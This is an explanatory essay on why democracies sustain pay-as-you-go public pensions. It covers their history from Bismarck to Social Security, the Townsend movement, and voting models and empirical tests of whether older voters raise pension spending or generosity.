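# Why Democracies Keep Paying Pensions to the Non-Working Old

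## What is a public pension, and why is its survival puzzling?

A public pension is a regular payment that a government makes to people above a set age, usually for as long as they live. Across the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, pensions and other public transfers supply more than 60 percent of old people's income, according to *Pension Shock*, a 2017 article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine.

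Most of these pensions are pay-as-you-go, meaning the government collects money from people who work this year and pays it to people who are retired this year. Galasso and Profeta (2002), in *The political economy of social security*, a survey of the economic literature, describe the usual arrangement as a payroll tax on current workers that finances a benefit for former workers. The government therefore pays out workers' contributions almost at once as other people's pensions, instead of saving or investing them. In return, workers get an expectation that later workers will fund their pensions the same way.

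In a funded pension, contributions buy shares, bonds or buildings, and the retiree lives on the income and the sale of those assets. Each generation saves for its own retirement, so no money has to pass from young to old, as the think tank ECAEF explains in *The World Bank's 'Averting the Old- Age Crisis' revisited, 32 years on*. The 1994 World Bank report that ECAEF revisits urged countries to move much of their pension provision in this direction. Pension assets in OECD countries reached 78 trillion dollars at the end of 2025, according to the OECD's *Pensions and insurance*, though 7.3 trillion of that consists of reserves held by public pay-as-you-go schemes.

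The difference matters for security. A government that seizes the assets in a pension fund commits expropriation, since it takes property that someone already owns. A government that trims a pay-as-you-go pension merely pays out less next year than people had counted on. (How far the law treats these as different acts varies by country.)

Means-tested aid goes only to people whose income or wealth falls below a limit, so a retiree with a good private income gets nothing. A contributory pension depends on a record of earlier payments, so a rich retiree with a full record receives it, while a poor retiree without a record may not. Canada has both kinds of program. The Canada Pension Plan pays people based on their contributions, and the Guaranteed Income Supplement uses general taxes to top up the incomes of old people who have low incomes. A pension is often both contributory and pay-as-you-go,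 because "contributory" describes who qualifies and "pay-as-you-go" describes where the money comes from.

### The budget rule

A pay-as-you-go scheme without reserves or outside money has to balance every year, and this ties its main quantities together. Suppose there are W workers who earn an average wage w and pay a share c of it, the contribution rate. The scheme then takes in c × w × W. Suppose there are R retirees with an average pension p. The scheme pays out p × R. Setting the two equal and dividing by total wages gives

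c = (p / w) × (R / W).

The first term on the right is the replacement rate, defined here as the average pension divided by the average wage. (Elsewhere, "replacement rate" often means a retiree's pension as a share of their own former earnings.) The second term is the number of retirees per worker. So the contribution rate equals the replacement rate times the number of retirees per worker.

If the replacement rate is 50 percent and there are four workers per retiree, each worker must give up 0.5 × 1/4, or 12.5 percent, of wages. The table repeats this calculation for ratios down to one and a half workers per retiree and shows how the relative position of workers and retirees changes if there are no other taxes.

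| Workers per retiree | Contribution rate | Share of the wage a worker keeps | Pension compared with what a worker keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 57% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 75% |

As the last column shows, if a government holds the pension at half the gross wage while the population ages, workers bear the whole cost of aging and retirees' incomes rise relative to theirs. If it fixes the contribution rate instead, retirees bear the cost. At a fixed 12.5 percent, a drop from four workers per retiree to two cuts the pension from 50 percent of the average wage to 25 percent.

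Governments can change any of the three terms. The OECD's *Old-age pensions* summarizes a 2026 OECD survey of budget savings that includes examples of each. Korea is raising its contribution rate from 9 percent to 13 percent by 2033. Czechia is cutting the pension that workers earn for each year of work from 1.5 percent of counted earnings to 1.45 percent, so a 40-year career will bring a pension of 58 percent of those earnings instead of 60. Denmark will raise its pension age from 69 to 70 from 2040, so some people who would have retired will keep working. A government can also break the rule by borrowing or by using other taxes. The OECD estimates that at least a quarter of Italy's pension spending comes from sources other than pension contributions.

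### How much, and for how many

The usual measure of aging is the dependency ratio, normally given as the number of people aged 65 and over per 100 people of working age (20 to 64). The table shows it alongside public spending on old-age and survivors' pensions. The spending data come from the OECD's *Public expenditure on pensions*, whose latest figures are for 2021 in Italy and Germany, 2022 in France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and 2023 in the United States. The population data come from the OECD's *Demographic old-age to working-age ratio*, which uses United Nations projections for 2054.

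| | Pension spending, % of GDP, 1990 | Latest | People 65+ per 100 aged 20–64, 1994 | 2024 | 2054 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 11.3 | 16.1 | 27.0 | 42.0 | 76.6 |
| France | 10.5 | 13.4 | 25.3 | 40.2 | 53.4 |
| Germany | 9.5 | 10.8 | 24.1 | 39.8 | 59.7 |
| Japan | 4.6 | 9.2 | 22.6 | 54.9 | 80.0 |
| United Kingdom | 6.8 | 7.1 | 27.3 | 34.0 | 46.1 |
| United States | 5.8 | 7.3 | 21.0 | 30.8 | 42.9 |
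| OECD average | 5.9 | 8.1 | 20.8 | 32.6 | 55.2 |

All six countries spend more on public pensions than they did in 1990, but aging alone does not determine how much they spend. Japan has by far the oldest population but spends less than Italy, France or Germany. France and Germany have almost the same dependency ratio, but their pension spending differs by 2.6 percent of GDP.

The dependency ratio also understates the load on workers, because it counts people by age, whether or not they have a job. Journalists often overlook this. The trade magazine European Pensions, in *OECD urges France to revive pension reform*, reports 2.5 workers for every person over 65 in France in 2024, but that figure is the inverse of the dependency ratio of 40 and includes everyone of working age who has no job. ANSA's *Italy's pension expenditure 15.3% of GDP in 2025* (2025) reports that Italy's pension agency,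 INPS, expected the number of people claiming pensions in 2025 to equal 76.4 percent of the number in employment, while the country's dependency ratio is 42. The gap is wide because many Italians of working age have no paid job and many people draw a pension before 65. With 76.4 percent and a replacement rate of 50 percent, the budget rule gives a contribution rate of 38 percent of wages.

The OECD's country figures start in 1990, and the steepest growth came earlier. In the advanced economies as a whole, pension spending rose from about 4 percent of GDP in 1970 to nearly 9 percent in 2015. *Pension Shock* puts this down largely to aging, which seems to be about half right. The IMF economist Baoping Shang (2012), in *The Challenge of Public Pension Reform*, split the growth into its parts:

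| Contribution to growth, points of GDP | 1970–1990 | 1990–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Aging | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Higher replacement rates | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Eligibility | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Labor force participation | −0.1 | −0.5 |

Over the full forty years, aging added 2.4 points, and governments' choice to raise replacement rates added another 2.4. Governments mostly made pensions bigger in the first twenty years, then mostly paid for more pensioners in the next twenty while tightening the rules on who could claim.

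### The puzzle

Why do workers keep paying for public pensions when retirees produce little for the market? Many retirees look after grandchildren or do other unpaid work, but as a group they have no labor to withdraw. Train drivers can stop the trains by striking, while a strike by pensioners wouldn't disrupt most workplaces.

Retirees are not a majority either. If we rank voters by what they want, the one in the middle is the median voter, whose choice wins a simple majority vote. If people's wishes about pensions follow their age, the median voter is the voter of median age. Galasso and Profeta cite calculations that put this voter's age at 44 in American presidential elections, about two decades before receiving a pension.

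Paying into a public pension also doesn't guarantee a worker a pension later. A 30-year-old's contributions go to people who are already old, and the people who might one day fund that worker's pension are children or not yet born. No contract binds them to pay, and any parliament can change the rules before the worker retires. Galasso and Profeta point out that a young worker who expects the scheme to be gone by retirement sees the tax as a pure cost and would generally refuse to support the scheme. Its survival therefore seems to depend on people expecting it to last.

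The early growth of public pensions is easier to explain than their later growth. According to the OECD, the number of workers per retiree stayed roughly constant from the 1950s to the 1980s because large postwar cohorts were entering work. Governments made their big expansions in the 1960s and 1970s, when this ratio kept the cost of funding pensions low, and retirees of that time received benefits worth more than they had paid in. Between the 1990s and the mid-2000s, the working-age share of the population began to fall after a long rise. Birth rates had already dropped below replacement level. A given pension became more expensive to fund and new entrants got a worse deal, yet the transfers kept growing.

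### What exactly has lasted?

People who say that pensions have survived may mean that total spending has held up, that current retirees still get as much as before, or that future retirees can still expect what their parents got. One of these can be true when another is false. If the number of retirees grows by half while each pension shrinks by a fifth, total spending rises by 20 percent, and someone looking only at the budget would conclude that pensioners were doing well.

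Total spending has been the most durable. It rose from an average of 6.7 percent of GDP in 2000 to 8.1 percent in the latest figures, and the OECD expects it to rise further in 22 member countries by 2050. But spending has grown more slowly than the old population. It has risen by about a fifth since 2000, while the dependency ratio rose by half, from 22 to 33 per hundred between 2000 and 2025, according to the OECD's *Recent pension reforms*. This doesn't necessarily mean that pensions have shrunk, since later retirement and higher employment also hold down spending as a share of GDP. The OECD estimates that higher employment alone lowered average spending by 1.1 points of GDP between 2000 and 2017, while aging alone would have raised it by 2.5 points.

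Generosity, the benefit per retiree, is therefore separate from total spending, and governments sometimes cut it for people who have already retired. Slovakia is freezing its "13th month" pension, a yearly bonus, from 2026 to 2028. Belgium gives pensions above 5,182 euros a fixed amount instead of full indexation. Neither measure changes the ordinary monthly pension of most retirees.

Governments have made larger cuts to the pensions promised to future retirees. New benefit formulas in many countries will pay less relative to wages, and pension ages are rising. The OECD calculates that an average earner who starts work now can expect an after-tax pension of 63 percent of net wages on average across its member countries, but less than 40 percent in Estonia, Ireland, Korea and Lithuania. Retirees whose pensions replace a smaller share of wages will fall further behind the workers around them,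 but they can still be better off than earlier retirees. If real wages double over a career, 40 percent of the later wage buys a third more than 60 percent of the earlier one.

For Italy, the answer depends on the version of the question. In 1995 the country adopted a less generous formula, which credits each worker's contributions to an account on paper and converts the balance into a pension based on life expectancy at retirement. The contributions still go straight to current retirees. According to the OECD, the change was so gradual that the new formula did not apply at all to about half of new retirees until 2021, and it will apply in full to all new pensioners only from around 2040. ANSA reports that INPS expects spending to rise from 15.3 percent of GDP in 2025 to 17.1 percent in 2040, then fall to 14.1 percent by 2060. So spending is expected to keep growing until 2040, people who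 retired under the old rules keep their pensions, and young Italians have already lost part of what older colleagues got.

A support is any reason or institution that helps keep a pension in place. Scholars and politicians have proposed several. Old people may win pensions by voting or lobbying, because they care more about this issue than the young do. Workers may vote for pensions because they expect to grow old and draw one. Adult children may back them because pensions shift a cost from the family to the state. Many people believe in an earned entitlement, a right to a pension that retirees acquired by working or paying for it. Reformers tend to use grandfathering, which exempts people who already receive a pension, or soon will, from a change in the rules. This may keep the most likely opponents quiet. In some countries, judges can strike down cuts that a majority has voted for.

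## Why did states start paying pensions to the old?

Even if old people's votes keep pensions in place today, they mostly did not create the earliest national pension laws. Germany's chancellor wanted to weaken the socialists, Danish farmers wanted to keep their laborers, and Britain's pension was meant as an alternative to the workhouse. In the United States, a mass movement of old people demanded pensions before the federal government introduced them, but historians disagree about how much the movement achieved.

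### The founding laws

| Law | Pension age | Who paid | Who qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1889 | 70 | Workers and employers equally, plus 50 marks a year per pension from the government | Wage earners, and salaried employees earning up to 2,000 marks a year |
| Denmark, 1891 | 60 | Taxpayers | Poor people of good conduct who had taken no poor relief for ten years |
| New Zealand, 1898 | 65 | Taxpayers | Old people of limited means |
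| Britain, 1908 | 70 | Taxpayers, almost entirely the richest 1 percent | People with incomes below 54 percent of average earnings |
| United States, 1935 | 65 | Workers and employers, through a payroll tax | Retired workers from commerce and industry |

Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, suppressed the labor movement by law and then offered workers insurance against old age and invalidity. He hoped that workers entitled to government money would lose interest in overthrowing the government, according to the Committee on Economic Security's *Financial History of the Workers' Invalidity, Old-Age, and Survivors' Insurance of Germany*, which US officials compiled while planning their own scheme. Parliament passed the insurance law by only 20 votes, with the labor party against it.

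The pension was small, averaging about 28 percent of the average wage in the first decade. The law's framers meant it as a supplement for old people who still earned something, and those who could no longer work could switch to a higher invalidity pension. It was also cheap. In the early 1890s there was roughly one pensioner for every hundred insured workers, and workers and employers together paid about 2 percent of wages. According to the Social Security Administration's *Otto von Bismarck*, the law set the pension age at 70, when Bismarck was 74, and Germany lowered it to 65 only in 1916, 18 years after his death. The popular story that he chose 65 because it was his own age is therefore wrong.

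Danish politicians studied the German scheme and rejected it. According to *German social insurance as a negative foil in Danish policy debates* (Petersen, Andersen and Petersen, 2011), they objected to compulsory insurance as an attack on individual freedom, and employer contributions would have hurt farmers, the dominant political group. Denmark instead changed its poor law, under which people who took relief lost civil and political rights. The 1891 Act let poor people over 60 draw tax-financed support without losing those rights if they passed several tests of character, and officials decided how much each person needed. A pamphlet of the period, *The Danish Pension System*, described the result as "rather a poor law than a pension law".

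Denmark adopted pensions largely for agricultural reasons. In the 1880s farmers' selling prices fell while their costs rose, and laborers were leaving the land. Farmers began to favor social reforms that would make rural life more attractive, preferably with townspeople paying more of the taxes. A quarrel over the constitution between the conservative Right and the moderate Liberals had blocked reform for almost two decades. In January 1890 the Social Democrats won a rural seat, which helped push the two sides into a deal that included pensions. *The Danish 1891 Act on Old Age Relief* (2009) uses this history to challenge the usual assumption that public pensions grow out of industrialization.

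New Zealand followed with a means-tested pension in 1898, and Britain adopted a larger one in 1908. *Pension Incentives and Labor Supply* (Giesecke and Jaeger, 2021) traces the British law to dissatisfaction with poor relief. In 1906, about 23 percent of people aged 70 and over in England were on relief. They lost the vote and often had to live in a workhouse. The new pension paid 5 shillings a week, about 22 percent of average earnings, and people could apply for it at the post office. By 1911, 613,873 of the 1,068,486 people aged 70 and over in England and Wales were receiving it. The number of people on poor relief fell by about 122,000 between 1908 and 1912, almost exactly the number of old people who moved from relief to a pension.

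An earlier British proposal had set the pension age at 65, but the government thought this too expensive. Even at 70, the pension took 5.7 percent of the national budget in 1911. Ordinary workers hardly noticed, because only about a million people paid income tax and the government raised rates only for the richest of them. So the question of why workers pay for other people's pensions barely arose in Britain at the start. It was a slightly bigger question in Germany, where pensions took around 1 percent of a worker's wage.

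The United States acted much later and in an emergency. In the spring of 1934 a quarter of American workers had no job and almost half of old people were poor, according to Balducchi's *Iowans Harry Hopkins and Henry A. Wallace Helped Craft Social Security's Blueprint*. Just over 12 million people, a little under a tenth of the population, were 60 or older. The Social Security Act of 1935 set up two programs for old people. One gave federal money to the states for aid to those in need. The other was the contributory pension that Americans now call Social Security, which at first left out farm and domestic workers.

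### The Townsend movement

In September 1933 Francis Townsend, an unemployed 66-year-old doctor, wrote to his local newspaper in Long Beach, California, with a plan to end both the Depression and poverty in old age. The government would pay $200 a month to every citizen aged 60 or over who stopped working, and each recipient would have to spend the money within the month. A 2 percent tax on every transaction would fund the pensions. Townsend argued that retirement would free up jobs for the young and that the spending would revive the economy.

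The Townsend Plan offered each old person $2,400 a year, when output per person in 1935 was about $570. Mitchell (2001), in *Townsend and Roosevelt*, calculates that paying everyone over 60 would have taken about 40 percent of GDP, roughly five times the share the average OECD country spends on public pensions today. The plan's 2 percent tax would have fallen on coal sold to a steel mill, on the steel sold to a car factory and on the finished car, so prices would have risen by far more than 2 percent.

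The plan was nevertheless very popular. The UCI School of Social Sciences' *The Townsend Plan* (2024) puts the movement's peak at 8,000 clubs and two million members, about one for every six Americans over 60. By the late 1930s, more than 100 members of Congress belonged to a Townsend caucus. President Franklin Roosevelt's administration was worried enough to ask the FBI to investigate the organization in 1934, and two years later it backed a congressional inquiry designed to discredit Townsend.

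But old people were split over his plan. In a 1939 poll that Mitchell reproduces, 46 percent of people over 60 favored it and 46 percent opposed it, while 31 percent of people under 30 were in favor. Support varied much more with income than with age, from 17 percent among people with above-average means to 69 percent among those on relief or old-age assistance.

Sources differ on how much the movement shaped the 1935 Act. The historian Linda Gordon, in History News Network's *Creating the “Senior Citizen” Political Identity*, calls it "arguably the major force" behind the pensions. Mitchell suggests it could have had this influence because, with Townsend's plan before Congress, Roosevelt's became the moderate option, and conservatives who voted against both would have looked like enemies of the old. The Social Security Administration's official history, *The Townsend Plan Movement*, is more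 cautious and finds "some evidence" that Townsend's growing influence prodded Roosevelt into introducing his proposal.

The timing counts against the strongest version of this claim. A bill to give states up to $15 a month for each old person in need passed the House of Representatives in 1933 and again in 1934, and Townsend published his first letter only in the autumn of 1933. The bill failed in the Senate, which Gordon takes as a sign of strong resistance. But a contemporary article in The Nation, *‘Social Security’ Under the New Deal*, says Congress would have passed such a law if Roosevelt had not promised a broader program for 1935. Thomas Eliot, a lawyer who helped draft the 1935 Act, was also later surprised that the bill failed, since congressmen knew that old people vote. If The Nation and Eliot are right, federal aid for poor old people was probably coming even without Townsend.

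But Townsend's followers disliked the contributory pension. It paid nothing in 1935 and required years of work, and someone who earned an average of $100 a month for 40 years would get only $35 a month. Specialists had been interested in social insurance since before the Depression, according to Frances Perkins, Roosevelt's labor secretary, but it was not certain to be included in the Act. J. Douglas Brown, an economist who worked on the plan, recalled that old-age insurance "hung in the balance" between September 1934 and January 1935, when letters supporting Townsend were pouring into Congress. The movement may well have won votes for the contributory pension, but it can't explain the form that pension took.

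The Townsend movement's influence is easier to see in 1939, when Congress moved the first monthly pensions forward from 1942 to 1940 and abandoned the large reserve Roosevelt had wanted. Both changes partly met the Townsend clubs' demand for pensions paid soon and from current taxes. Mitchell links the move away from a reserve to the clubs' continued agitation, but he shows only that the pressure existed when Congress acted.

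### Why Roosevelt wanted workers to pay

The Social Security payroll tax took money from workers during a depression. In the summer of 1941 Luther Gulick, an expert on public administration who was studying taxes for the Treasury, told Roosevelt that the tax had been a mistake. Roosevelt agreed about the economics but replied that the tax had always been about politics. He said it gave contributors a legal, moral and political right to their pensions, so that "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". He also thought that paying in would stop people from seeing the pension as relief.

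This remark may be the most quoted explanation of why contributory pensions last, but we know it only from a memorandum of the conversation that Gulick wrote for his files. Arthur Schlesinger first published the quotation in 1958, in his history of Roosevelt's presidency, with a footnote so unclear that some scholars credited the story to Perkins or to another adviser, Rexford Tugwell. The Social Security Administration's *Luther Gulick Memorandum re: Famous FDR Quote* reproduces the whole document and shows that the quotation came from Gulick. It doesn't show whether Roosevelt reasoned this way in 1935, since he was speaking six years later and answering a critic.

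His argument is a clear early statement of earned entitlement as a political strategy. A government that pays for pensions out of general taxes can present a cut as a saving on welfare. If workers have seen a deduction on every payslip, the same cut looks like a broken bargain, even when the government spent their contributions long ago on other people's pensions.

### The first generation's gain

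The first people to retire got pensions that had little to do with how much they had paid in. Ida May Fuller, a legal secretary from Vermont, had paid the new tax for just under three years when she stopped at a Social Security office in 1939 to ask whether she was owed anything. She became the first person to receive a monthly Social Security pension. According to *Details of Ida May Fuller's Payroll Tax Contributions* (DeWitt 1996), she had paid $24.75, or 1 percent of $2,475 in earnings. Her first check, dated January 31, 1940, was for $22.54.

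By her second check, Fuller had received more than she had ever paid. If we count her employer's matching tax as hers too, it took three checks. She lived to 100 and collected $22,888.92, more than 900 times her contributions. Her long life and later benefit increases make this an extreme case, but if she had lived an ordinary lifespan and drawn ten years of checks at the original amount, she would still have collected $2,704.80, or 109 times what she paid.

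Gains like this are possible because all workers in a new scheme start paying at once, while people about to retire have paid little or nothing. A funded pension could have paid Fuller only her $24.75 plus interest. Under pay-as-you-go, other workers' taxes made up the difference. *The End of Retirement*, an essay in the journal Logos, notes that people who are middle-aged when a scheme begins do best, since they pay for only part of a career. Later generations pay throughout their careers. Governments can repeat the gain on a smaller scale by raising taxes and benefits together, because people close to retirement then get the higher pension after paying the higher tax for only a few years.

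Germany wrote a similar advantage into its law. Workers normally needed 1,200 weeks of contributions, but those who were over 40 when the scheme began and could show three years of recent employment needed 47 fewer weeks for each year above that age. A 50-year-old therefore needed 730 weeks and a 60-year-old 260. A 70-year-old could claim a full pension after paying for a single week.

Neither Germany nor the United States originally planned to run a pure pay-as-you-go scheme. Germany's scheme had built up a reserve of about 2 billion marks by 1913, but the inflation that followed wiped out all but 15.5 percent of its capital. After that, it paid pensions mainly out of current contributions. In the United States, Congress chose to move toward pay-as-you-go funding.

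### Which came first, the pension or the organized old?

Old voters can't have been the main force behind the European laws. Women could not vote in national elections in Germany, Denmark or Britain when these laws passed. Denmark and Britain also denied the vote to old people on poor relief, which excluded many of those who most needed a pension.

*The End of Retirement* favors another explanation, that generous pensions come from the struggle between labor and capital and have little to do with the power of the old. This only partly fits the founding cases, where the labor movement mattered mostly as a threat. Fear of socialism played a part in both Germany and Denmark, but Germany's labor party voted against the pension, and Denmark's pension came from a bargain between farmers and conservatives.

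Once pensions existed, people organized around them. Germany's Social Democrats opened offices across the country to help workers claim what they were due, and campaigned against "hunger pensions" that were too small to live on. In the 1920s, when labor had real political power, the average pension rose to about three times its prewar level in marks, and from about 28 percent of the average wage to about 35 percent. The American program grew similarly in the 1950s, when Congress repeatedly raised benefits and extended coverage to new occupations. Yellin argues in *Bringing the Constituents Back In* that historians have overlooked the role of ordinary Americans, who sent Congress huge numbers of letters about the program.

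*Social Movements and “Social Security”* (2023) suggests that this happens because a law sorts people into categories that shape the political groups that form later. A factory worker and a shop clerk may have little in common until both become Social Security beneficiaries, with the same interest in next year's check.

The Townsend clubs complicate this account because they came before the federal pension. Gordon argues that old people had never before organized to advance their interests as old people, and that the movement created the "senior citizen" as a political identity. Its members were writing to Congress in 1934, six years before Fuller got her first check, so the promise of a pension was enough to bring them together.

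## Do the old win pensions by outvoting the young?

Retirees can't outvote everyone else, because they are a minority of voters even in aging countries. They could still win generous pensions if the voter in the middle is close to retirement, if parties can win their votes more easily than young people's votes, or if they concentrate on pensions while workers spread their efforts over many issues. There is good evidence that aging raises total pension spending, but much weaker evidence that older voters make each pension bigger.

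Old people do vote more than young people. In the United States around 2000, turnout was twice as high among people in their sixties as among people under 30, as Galasso and Profeta (2004) report in *Lessons for an ageing society*. In France it was almost 50 percent higher. The median age in the United States was 43 among eligible voters and 47 among those who voted, though in 2002 Galasso and Profeta had cited an earlier estimate of 44 for those who voted in presidential elections. In Spain, unequal turnout raised the median only from 43 to 44.

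### The voter in the middle

In median voter models, people vote on the contribution rate and the voter in the middle decides it. Voters can't recover what they have already paid in, so they weigh the contributions they still have to make against the pension they expect. In Galasso and Profeta's figures, the Spanish median voter of 2000 was 44 and could expect 19 more years of contributions and 12 years of pension. By 2050 the median voter would be 57, with 8 years of contributions left and 14 years of pension. An older electorate should therefore want a bigger scheme.

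But aging also gives voters of every age a reason to save privately instead, because contributions buy a smaller pension when there are fewer workers per retiree. Galasso and Profeta tried to measure both effects in six countries. They built a model that reproduced each country's contribution rate around 2000, then entered the population, productivity growth and median voter's age forecast for 2050. In another run, they kept the median voter's age at its 2000 level. The difference between the two runs is the effect of older voters.

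| | Contribution rate, 2000 | 2050 | Replacement rate, 2000 | Change from population and economy | Change from older median voter | Replacement rate, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 22.4% | 31.3% | 49.2% | −17.3 | +10.0 | 41.9% |
| Germany | 23.8% | 37.7% | 68.3% | −46.2 | +33.3 | 55.4% |
| Italy | 38.0% | 50.0% | 73.6% | −33.1 | +15.0 | 55.5% |
| Spain | 21.3% | 45.5% | 67.9% | −55.7 | +52.4 | 64.6% |
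| United Kingdom | 14.5% | 33.2% | 75.8% | −21.9 | +41.3 | 95.2% |
| United States | 9.7% | 21.6% | 41.9% | −1.4 | +15.2 | 55.7% |

The replacement rate here is the pension as a share of the retiree's last wage. The model assumes that people keep retiring at the same age as in 2000.

Older voters push the replacement rate up in all six countries, yet it still falls in four of them. In Spain, the rate would drop from 68 percent to about 12 percent if the median voter stayed 44, but it falls only to 65 percent with a median voter of 57. In this model, older voters therefore have a large influence on Spanish pensions even though pensions fall slightly.

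The model has people vote once and treats the result as binding for good, although real parliaments can change the rate every year.

### Voters who might switch

Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt (2005), in *Sustaining Social Security*, object that median voter models give retirees either too little influence or too much. In a simple model with one group of workers and one of retirees, the workers decide everything as long as they are the majority, but a small change in population can let the retirees decide everything instead. Adding retirees also has no direct effect on the outcome unless it changes who the median voter is.

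Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt use a probabilistic voting model instead. Voters care about pensions and about things a party can't change during a campaign, such as its ideology, and parties don't know exactly how much these will matter on election day. Promising a slightly higher pension therefore makes each retiree a little more likely to vote for the party. Parties give the most weight to groups whose members readily switch votes over the policy, even if those groups are minorities. The two parties end up offering the same pension.

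The arithmetic is easiest to see if nobody has savings. Suppose each worker earns a wage of 1 and pays a share τ of it, and there are ν workers per retiree. A worker keeps 1 − τ and a retiree gets ντ. Let ω be the political weight of one retiree compared with one worker. If an extra euro matters less to people the more they have, in the way that a logarithm describes, the parties choose τ to maximize

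ω ln(ντ) + ν ln(1 − τ),

which gives τ = ω / (ω + ν).

With equal weights (ω = 1) and four workers per retiree, the contribution rate is 20 percent and the pension is 80 percent of the gross wage. With two workers per retiree, the contribution rate, and with it total pension spending as a share of wages, rises to 33 percent, but each retiree's pension falls to 67 percent of the gross wage. Retirees have not lost influence, since their pension still equals a worker's wage after contributions. Their pension falls because each worker now supports twice as many retirees, so the parties lose more workers' votes by offering a given pension.

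The full model, which includes savings, also predicts larger schemes and, eventually, smaller pensions. It adds a reason for young voters to accept high contributions. Contributions reduce saving, so capital becomes scarcer and the young earn a higher return on what they do save. Scarcer capital also lowers wages, but mainly for people who are too young to vote or not yet born. Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt conclude that voters choose larger transfers than a government would if it also counted the welfare of future generations.

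### Retirees with a single cause

Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin (2003), in *Social Security, Retirement, and the Single-Mindedness of the Electorate*, argue that retirees switch parties over pensions more readily than workers do because they have stopped working. A 40-year-old doctor cares about doctors' pay and about policies for people that age, and has to divide time and effort between them. A retired doctor can concentrate on pensions and health care.

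Their model has four groups of equal size: the young and the old in each of two occupations. Before the election, each group campaigns to persuade the others to care about how much its members work. Candidates then offer taxes and transfers to each group. The old win a transfer from the young and taxes that encourage the old to retire. Retirement makes them even more single-minded. The old can therefore win without outnumbering the young.

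This helps explain an odd feature of pensions that the other two models don't cover. In 1995, the rules in 55 of 73 countries encouraged old people to stop working. Spain and Belgium refused a pension to anyone with any income from work. Yet in 89 percent of countries, retirees could have large incomes from shares or property and lose little or none of their pension. Penalizing wages but not investment income would be strange if governments only wanted to relieve poverty.

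Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin also point to lobbying. *Fortune* magazine polled 329 Washington insiders, including members of Congress and White House officials, about the influence of 120 lobbies. AARP, the main American lobby for older people, then had 34.8 million members. It ranked first in the first three annual polls and second in 2001. Of the 87 groups on the 2001 list, two represented the old and 48 represented people in particular kinds of work. *Fortune* said AARP lost first place because it admitted people from the age of 50, many of whom wanted to change Social Security, while its retired members wanted to keep it unchanged.

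This is evidence of AARP's reputation, which may differ from its effect on legislation. Still, politicians who believe a lobby can punish them may avoid offending it even if it can't.

Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin make a weaker argument when they take the growth of spending as a sign that the old were gaining power. Social Security grew from 0.3 percent of American GDP in 1950 to 4.7 percent in 1996, while the share of people aged 65 and over rose only from 8.1 to 12.8 percent. But in 1950 the program was still young and excluded many occupations. It would have grown a great deal as more workers retired with full earnings records, even if the old had gained no influence.

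The political scientist Andrea Campbell argues that pensions themselves make old people politically active. *When habit prevails* tested part of this idea using higher pensions for public employees in Illinois, and found that the extra money did not lead more retirees to vote. This may be because most old people who are willing to vote already do so out of habit. The result doesn't show whether retirees would react to a cut.

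### What the cross-country tests found

If older voters push up pensions, countries whose electorates age faster should raise benefits faster. The economists Breyer and Craig tested this in 1997 on 20 OECD countries, using data from 1960, 1970, 1980 and 1990. *The Graying of the Median Voter* (Hollanders and Koster, 2011) reports that Breyer and Craig found pension spending to be 0.4 to 0.6 percent of GDP higher for each additional year of the median voter's age. Benefits per retiree were also higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

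Tepe and Vanhuysse (2009), in *Are Aging OECD Welfare States on the Path to Gerontocracy?*, found a similar result for 18 democracies from 1980 to 2002, when electorates began to age much faster. Total spending rose with aging, while the generosity of individual pensions stayed the same or fell.

When a population ages, voters get older and the number of retirees grows, so total spending could rise because of the extra retirees alone. Hollanders and Koster (2013), in *Aging and the Politics of the Welfare State*, tried to separate the two effects by including both the median age and the dependency ratio in the same regression. Their data covered 30 OECD countries at five-year intervals from 1980 to 2010, but gaps left only 105 observations from 22 countries for benefits and 110 from 23 for spending. They compared each country with itself over time, controlling for economic growth, income,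 interest rates, union membership and the government's ideology.

| Estimated effect (standard error) | Benefit per retiree | Pension spending, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Median age, one more year | 34.8 (20.7) | 0.12 (0.11) |
| Dependency ratio, one more unit | −253.4 (126.9)* | 1.56 (0.53)* |
| Union membership, one more percentage point | 9.5 (3.1)* | 0.043 (0.018)* |

Asterisks mark results significant at the 5 percent level. The average benefit, in the same units, is 1,035.5. One unit of the dependency ratio appears to be ten more old people per hundred of working age, judging by the range of values.

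Hollanders and Koster found that the median age had no significant effect on either measure, including in all four alternative versions of their analysis. They concluded that the data don't support the median voter model. The dependency ratio's effect on spending also persisted in every version.

The effect of a larger old population on pension generosity is much less certain than its effect on spending. Hollanders and Koster describe the effect on generosity as positive, but the number in their table is negative, and it is not significant in any of the four alternatives. A negative effect would fit the spending result better. If pensions kept pace with the economy, ten more old people per hundred would raise spending by about 2.6 percent of GDP at the sample averages, but the estimated rise is only 1.56 percent.

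Older voters may still have an effect, even though the estimate is not statistically significant. The estimate of 34.8 means that each additional year of median age raises benefits by 3.4 percent of the average. Given its standard error, the data are compatible with anything from a small fall to a rise of about 7 percent, which would be very large over a decade. Median age is also a rough measure of voters' age, because it covers the whole population, including children, rather than only people who vote. And since the median age and the dependency ratio tend to rise together, a hundred or so observations may not be enough to separate their effects.

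The result is sensitive to the choice of data and model. In the earlier version of the study, Hollanders and Koster used data up to 2005 and did not control separately for the dependency ratio in the main regression. They found that an older median voter was associated with significantly *lower* benefits. When they added newer data and changed the model, the effect became positive but insignificant.

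The regressions test whether pensions rise with the median age, so even a precise estimate of zero would be weak evidence about whether the old have power. Retirees could be influential because they are well organized or because parties compete for their votes, and neither depends on the median age. The result for union members suggests that organization may matter, although it also loses significance in some versions. Japan has a very old electorate but not the highest pension spending.

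In theory, pensions could also be expected to shrink however strong the old are. Hollanders and Koster describe a model by Breyer and Stolte in which the older generation holds all political power. The old still wouldn't tax workers at 100 percent, because workers would respond to higher taxes by working less, and past some point a higher rate would bring in less money. As the number of retirees grows, more people share a limited amount of revenue, so contributions rise and individual pensions fall.

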